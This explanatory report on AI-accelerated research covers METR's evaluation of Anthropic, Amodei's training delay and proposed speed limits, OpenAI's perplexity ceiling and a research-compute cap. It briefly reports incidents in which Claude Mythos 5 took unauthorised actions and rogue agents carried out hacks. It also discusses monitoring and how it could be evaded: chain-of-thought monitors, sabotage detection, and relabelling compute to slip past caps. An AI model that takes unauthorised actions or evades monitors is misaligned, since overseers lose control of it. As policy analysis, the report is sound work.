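METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Its guess is that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes more important in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that this gives too little credit to the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

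progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective labour alone, progress speeds up by only 46%, because researchers lack the chips to test all their ideas. Doubling research compute as well would double progress. A company with more productive researchers would have good reason to buy that compute, and Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. The exact exponents are debatable, but if Tadepalli is broadly right, limiting research compute would slow the acceleration considerably, even with AI doing much of the research.

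### What an embedded evaluator can find

METR read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, so it could compare Anthropic's public claims with its internal views. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

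The difference matters because Anthropic's scaling policy sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have contributed, though Anthropic had already warned in its 2 November prospectus that the announcement was coming.

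METR has also shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, which was weak evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and framing.

Anthropic said it had redacted the November report to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety reason, since a detailed account of how to double the pace of research would help every rival. But withholding such information also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

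### The MisAnthropic Statement and unease among staff

Critics used the listing to attack Anthropic's reputation for safety. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose contact addresses are at the Center for AI Safety, concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control. It also says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

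The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project. Their aims differ. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier development, while Guillaume Verdon is a prominent advocate of speeding it up. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on openly shared models. The breadth of the coalition is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it is weak evidence for any particular alternative because the signatories want different things.

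The charge of racing is well supported, because Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends on leading the frontier. The charge that it weakened its pledges quietly is less fair, since it published the new policy, a change log and a long public defence. Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends on what it is compared with. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, gave it a C+ in July, above OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it could still be taking risks that the public would refuse.

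There is less public evidence of unease among Anthropic's staff. The prospectus acknowledges internal concern about existential risk, and employees have spoken publicly about the dangers of powerful AI. Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. Employees with such views may stay because they think their work lowers the risk, so their concern is not by itself a sign of revolt. It still gives management a reason to take safety seriously, since many employees joined to work on safety and could easily find other jobs.

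### What Amodei announced on 30 November

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined principles for legislation and listed several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for rivals or the law.

| Step | What it restricts | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January | The largest stage of training | Smaller internal research and development |
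| General releases of new advanced models pause | Access for the public | Sales of existing models |
| A trial 14-day wait follows the training of each model that advances the frontier | Using that model for research on better capabilities | Capability research with older models |
| More than 100 technical staff move to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Staff available for other technical work | The rest of the research programme |

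*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that the security work includes replacing some components from outside suppliers. The pause in releases, which Eadicicco reported, is meant to give safety measures such as misuse detection time to catch up. None of these steps reduces the amount of compute Anthropic is buying.

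The 14-day wait is a first, experimental step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It slows research very little because researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model made research 10% faster, going without it for two weeks would set research back by less than a day and a half. The wait is more valuable as time for testing. Before employees began using Mythos Preview widely in February, Anthropic had allowed one day for its alignment review.

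Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but an earlier pause did follow incidents. Anthropic had at first said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. At the start of September, however, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI had also stopped training that summer.

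### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers.

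The real loss is probably smaller. Anthropic's researchers keep working, so the January run can use better methods than a November run could have. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, as in the example in Anthropic's scaling policy, six weeks of progress is equivalent to about 13% more compute. New chips will also arrive in the meantime. The company had been renting extra compute at high prices, and can presumably use some of the chips reserved for pretraining to serve customers. It had also released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so few customers would have expected a new model in December.

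Anthropic's loss relative to OpenAI may be even smaller, because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own pauses. Anthropic could slow down in November without falling far behind its July position.

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and readers debated whether the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and was moving its compute to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be risking its reputation for very little. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by checking whether the company had scheduled a run for November and what it used its chips for instead.

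Moving 100 people disrupts other projects, which makes it less likely that the delay is purely cosmetic. Anthropic also acted alone, a month after Mowshowitz had read its prospectus as ruling that out. Karnofsky's argument against pausing alone was about pauses long enough for a company to lose its place at the frontier, and Anthropic chose a delay short enough to avoid that.

### The rise in the share price

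Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. That day Anthropic also published striking new results in cryptography, found by an unreleased Claude model, as the cybersecurity news site The Record reported. Investors could have bought the shares because of those results even if they disliked the delay, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution.

The stock had been trading for less than two weeks. Large daily swings are common that early, while investors are still working out what a company is worth. Some buyers may have read the delay as a sign that the next model was powerful enough to need better security, and so would sell well. At most, the rise shows that a six-week delay did not cause a sell-off. A delay that made Anthropic miss its revenue forecasts would be a much better test of how investors respond, though its effect would take more than one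 day's trading to see.

### The race to the top

Amodei's argument for building dangerous technology in order to make it safer is that other companies and countries will keep building it even if one careful company stays out. The size of the risk then depends on how they train, test and release their models. A company at the frontier can influence all three by publishing safety techniques for others to adopt, and by showing that a precaution is practical, which makes it harder for rivals to call it impossible.

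Competition for staff and customers also pushes AI companies toward safer practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Anthropic does not have to win for this to work, but he thinks it works better when the company is ahead. A leading company has more candidates to choose from and more customers to lose by behaving badly.

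Recent history supports the argument. Anthropic piloted the first safety framework in 2023, and eleven other companies had published one by the end of 2025. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI brought in four groups of assessors two months later. Governments and outside pressure also encouraged both changes, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit.

Critics reply that rivals copy capabilities too. Every time Anthropic takes the lead, other companies have a reason to raise more money, buy more chips and shorten their testing. Before founding Anthropic, Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, which did much to convince the industry that larger models were worth building. He concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has made mistakes in handling this tension. But he argues that the company has often given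 up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public for two months is one example.

The disagreement is about how much extra time is worth. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Roger Dearnaley supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, and 60% if a less careful rival does. On those numbers, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But the comparison assumes that the rival would move as fast without pressure from Anthropic. If Anthropic's absence slowed the whole field, and the added time raised the rival's chance above 80%, then a good outcome would be less likely with Anthropic in the lead. Nobody has measured that effect, and METR's finding makes it more important, because a faster leader leaves everyone less time to learn from each model.

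Companies also copy cheap precautions more readily than expensive ones. Publishing a framework or giving a few evaluators access costs little compared with a frontier training run. The evidence for a race to the top would be much stronger if a rival that had suffered no incident of its own delayed a major run because Anthropic had.

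## Proposals to limit the pace of every company at once

Anthropic's delay until January slows only Anthropic. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI also asked for limits that would bind their rivals. OpenAI proposed a shared ceiling on model capabilities, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait before using a new model for research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a plan to cap the share of compute that goes to AI research. The White House collected voluntary promises of oversight, and two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

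| Proposal | What it would limit | Yardstick | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's common limits | How capable any company's models may become | Perplexity and other measurements | Undecided |
| Amodei's principles for legislation | Training, release and research use of new models | Tests, capability thresholds and a waiting period | Government or licensed testers |
| AI Futures Project's cap | Share of compute used for AI research | Logs of computing jobs | Auditors, with legal penalties for false reports |
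| White House Accord | Nothing about pace | Internal and external audits | Company boards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and listed precursors | Definitions in the bill | Federal government |

### What perplexity measures

The idea of the shared ceiling came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that all developers should track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

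A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30, in units called nats. The average loss over a text of *N* tokens is the log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token | earlier tokens)

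Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a score that no model may go below.

OpenAI published its own scores with the essay. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them.

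| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki chose perplexity mainly because surprising new abilities come mostly from better prediction. A company can test only for abilities it has thought of, but a falling perplexity score is a warning that something new may appear. The score also means the same thing whether people or AI systems did the research. A limit on training compute, by contrast, becomes looser every year as better methods get more out of each chip. And because developers can estimate a training run's loss in advance, a regulator could in principle stop a run before it started.

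Any limit would have to come soon, because progress in pretraining seems to have accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a company almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

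### Why tokens are the wrong unit

Within hours of the essay, David Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. Anthropic's score per token is therefore lower even if its model is no better.

Suppose two models read the same text of 1,000 bytes, and the agreed limit is 0.50 nats per token.

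| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Distance from the limit | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.700 | 175 | 0.200 | 0.175 |
| Model B | 320 | 0.547 | 175 | 0.047 | 0.175 |

Both models predict the text equally well, but B seems to be four times closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the difference, since the text has 1,000 bytes however a company splits it up.

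Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Manheim accepts that the adjustment is possible, but objects that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a common rule would be unfair to them.

### What a score per byte still misses

The score also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, so a model trained with more emphasis on code could score better without being more capable in general. Ivanov tested open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous data in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the results. For a binding limit, an independent tester would still need a text that no company had seen. METR has staff inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it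 may be well placed to run the same hidden text through both companies' models.

A bigger problem is that reinforcement learning after pretraining and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable without changing the pretrained model's score. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have built a model roughly as capable as GPT-5.2.

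Ivanov estimated how quickly models would still improve under a limit on perplexity, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores on Epoch AI's combined index rose by 13.3 points a year at the frontier and by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, which is 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If closed models behave the same way, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move chips and staff to reinforcement learning.

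Companies could also cheat by making a model's score worse. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most measures unless a company deliberately sabotages its model on a known dataset. Keeping the test text hidden would make this harder, but a tester would also need to confirm that it had received the model the company was using.

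Finally, nobody knows which score is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70 either. That uncertainty is a reason to set the first limit early, but it also makes the limit partly arbitrary.

### What would lift OpenAI's limit

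Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would stay within the limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a person or another model read the reasoning that a model writes down. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay from September, Pachocki (2026) explains that he chose this example because better pretraining, which lowers perplexity, makes models smarter even without written reasoning and so gives monitors less to read.

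On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The fear that a rival would carry on was also central to the two-company example in the discussion of Anthropic's promise.

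Constantin notes that the statement sets no first limit, names no one to check compliance and specifies no penalty. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary by an education researcher, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair as the statement stands, but it would become a real limit if companies agreed on a number and a test that a model could fail. For instance, they could require monitors to catch 95 of every 100 acts of sabotage planted by outside testers.

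OpenAI has been more specific about enforcement elsewhere. In his September essay, Pachocki wanted governments to turn voluntary safety frameworks into mandatory standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that the company also wanted an international body able to slow AI development. Publishing the scores also had a drawback, since rivals can now see where OpenAI stands. By the end of November Anthropic had not published its own scores, and Mowshowitz complained that it had not named an alternative measure.

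### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. In a second essay in November, he outlined a federal law based on this idea. The table follows the summary in an AI newsletter, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

| Principle | What the law would require |
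|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access, on the model of bank supervisors |
| Speed limit on RSI | A wait before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one |
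| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up |

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei's proposal from June would let the government block releases. This law would also let testers stop training inside the company, which would cover research models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

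The newest idea is the speed limit. Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic is trying on its own. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 270 days at most, and probably by less, because researchers can use older models in the meantime. If AI later cuts the work to 20 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to as much as 110 days, which reduces output from about 18 new models a year to as few as three. A 14-day wait would still allow almost 11. The legal wait would therefore do little at today's pace and much more in the runaway acceleration that Amodei fears.

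A company might avoid the wait by training a series of models, each not "significantly" more capable than the one before. To prevent this, the law would need to base the requirement on total improvement since the last wait. Parekh reports that Anthropic's own version allows staff to use the new model for safety and security work immediately. That is sensible, but someone, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to check what they used it for.

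Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they follow the federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. Amodei's position on state laws conflicts with OpenAI's June proposal that Congress bar states from regulating the same risks.

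### A cap on research compute

The AI Futures Project would limit research instead of models. Its plan, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety work. A company that owes fixed payments for its chips would find this easier to accept than a halt, because it could sell the capacity it freed.

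In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, gives the best argument for a cap on research, which is that it slows the discovery of better methods. If companies agree not to build models above a certain level but carry on with research, they keep finding such methods, and capabilities could jump when the limit ends or someone steals them.

Suppose a company uses 64 of its 100 units of compute for research and must reduce that to 16. The formula Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, so cutting it to a quarter would reduce the speed of progress to 54% of what it was. Progress would slow even more if AI did much of the research, because AI researchers run on the same chips.

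A fixed percentage would quickly lose its effect, however. If the company quadruples its compute from 100 to 400 units in a year, 16% of the new total is 64 units, as much as it used before the cap. The law would have to lower the percentage each year or limit the absolute amount instead.

To verify a cap, an auditor could first estimate the company's total compute from purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity meters, then use sales records to roughly estimate how much went to customers. If the company reports 70 units for customers but the tokens it sold should have taken about 60, it has to account for the other ten. To check the compute that didn't go to customers, the auditor could use the job logs and random samples that Dean and Larsen designed for this purpose.

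Relabelling is the obvious way round the cap:

- In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts, which looks much like serving customers.
- A company could sell capacity to a friendly start-up that does research on its behalf.
- It could describe work that makes a product better as alignment research, since some projects really are both.

Random sampling would catch large-scale relabelling more often than small-scale relabelling. If 6% of the compute in the sampled categories were disguised research, a report's 30 projects would have an 84% chance of including at least one disguised project. If it were 1%, the chance would be 26%. The auditor would also have to recognise the project from its description. And if the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect means percentage points, a company with a cap of 16% could reach 22% undetected, over a third more research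 than the rules allowed.

That is a substantial leak, but the cap would still have cut research from 64% to 22%. A cap is most useful when it is far below what companies would otherwise do, because small violations then matter less.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

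The Accord does not slow any company down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) points out that it creates no legally binding rules. A company could train models as fast as it can and still pass an outside audit of its controls.

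The Accord could still lead to shared limits. Altman says the signatories agreed to establish safety standards, and that discussing perplexity could help them do so. Amodei says the Accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, which would provide the enforcer that OpenAI's proposal lacks. But Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes" three days before the signing, so his administration seems more likely to require audits than to limit training.

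### A ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, the libertarian magazine Reason objected that the ban would cover existing products (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*).

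The list of precursors is the most useful part of the bill and the hardest to write. If the law banned only superintelligence, officials could not act until superintelligence existed, which might be too late. But models already outperform people at many tasks, so a broad list would cover systems that businesses use every day. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, but that ban would face the same measurement problem as California's proposed cap. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress begins in January, and Trump could veto it.

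### Whether China would overtake

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei himself says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the leading companies produced two generations of models a year and each 90-day wait delayed them by the full 90 days, they would lose about six months a year, and their lead would be gone in one to two years.

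That is the worst case, since research would continue during each wait. Amodei replies, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States can also slow China down. Amodei supports three export control bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and wants safety talks with China at the same time. The two approaches may conflict, because China has less reason to accept joint limits while the United States is trying to restrict China's chip supply.

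Security probably matters more than the exact length of a pause. A company that pauses loses little of its lead if rivals have to make the same discoveries themselves, but it could lose all of it if someone steals its models and methods. This is a good reason to use the first months of any slowdown to improve security, as Anthropic says it is doing.

### Who gains from the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei suggested slowing it down, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that big American developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

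The suspicion is reasonable, but the proposals differ in how they would affect the leading companies. A perplexity limit shared by all companies would stop the most advanced one first and let the others catch up, so OpenAI and Anthropic would both give up some of their lead. A percentage cap on research compute would preserve the advantage of the company with the most chips. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators are easier for a rich company to afford, although Amodei would exempt companies well behind the frontier.

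Self-interest can also be a reason to oppose limits. Jensen Huang, who according to Parekh dissented from Amodei's first essay, runs Nvidia, which sells more chips when companies race. These interests are a reason to have legislators and independent experts set the limits, but they do not show whether the limits should be higher or lower.

### The case against slowing down

Some people oppose any slowdown because they think it would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and called such deaths a form of murder. Amodei shares part of the premise. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people would die because of a six-month delay, and supporters of pacing have to weigh those deaths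 against a lower risk of catastrophe.

The other main arguments for speed concern power and defence. OpenAI says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries see the most capable systems as increasingly vital to their security. An agency that could stop any company's training would also hold a great deal of power. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to build defences against dangerous AI made by others, but he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The defensive argument supports exempting security work more clearly than it supports a race in every area.

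The Trump administration was blunter, calling Amodei's first essay a hoax, according to Parekh. Calling it a hoax does not address his argument about risk, and the summer's break-ins make it hard to claim that the danger is invented.

### The case for stopping

Others think pacing is far too weak. Manheim would first halt all training until companies have agreed on rules. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop the car.

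Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to become extremely powerful. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, which is very little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years. The legal version would add 360 to 540 days. That could be enough time to test new monitoring methods properly, but it might not be enough to make them work.

Amodei rejects a halt because other countries would continue and because he believes companies can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Stein-Perlman objects that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Advocates of a halt therefore have to say what would end it, and companies that want to continue have to explain why they need less evidence than they would need to resume after a halt.
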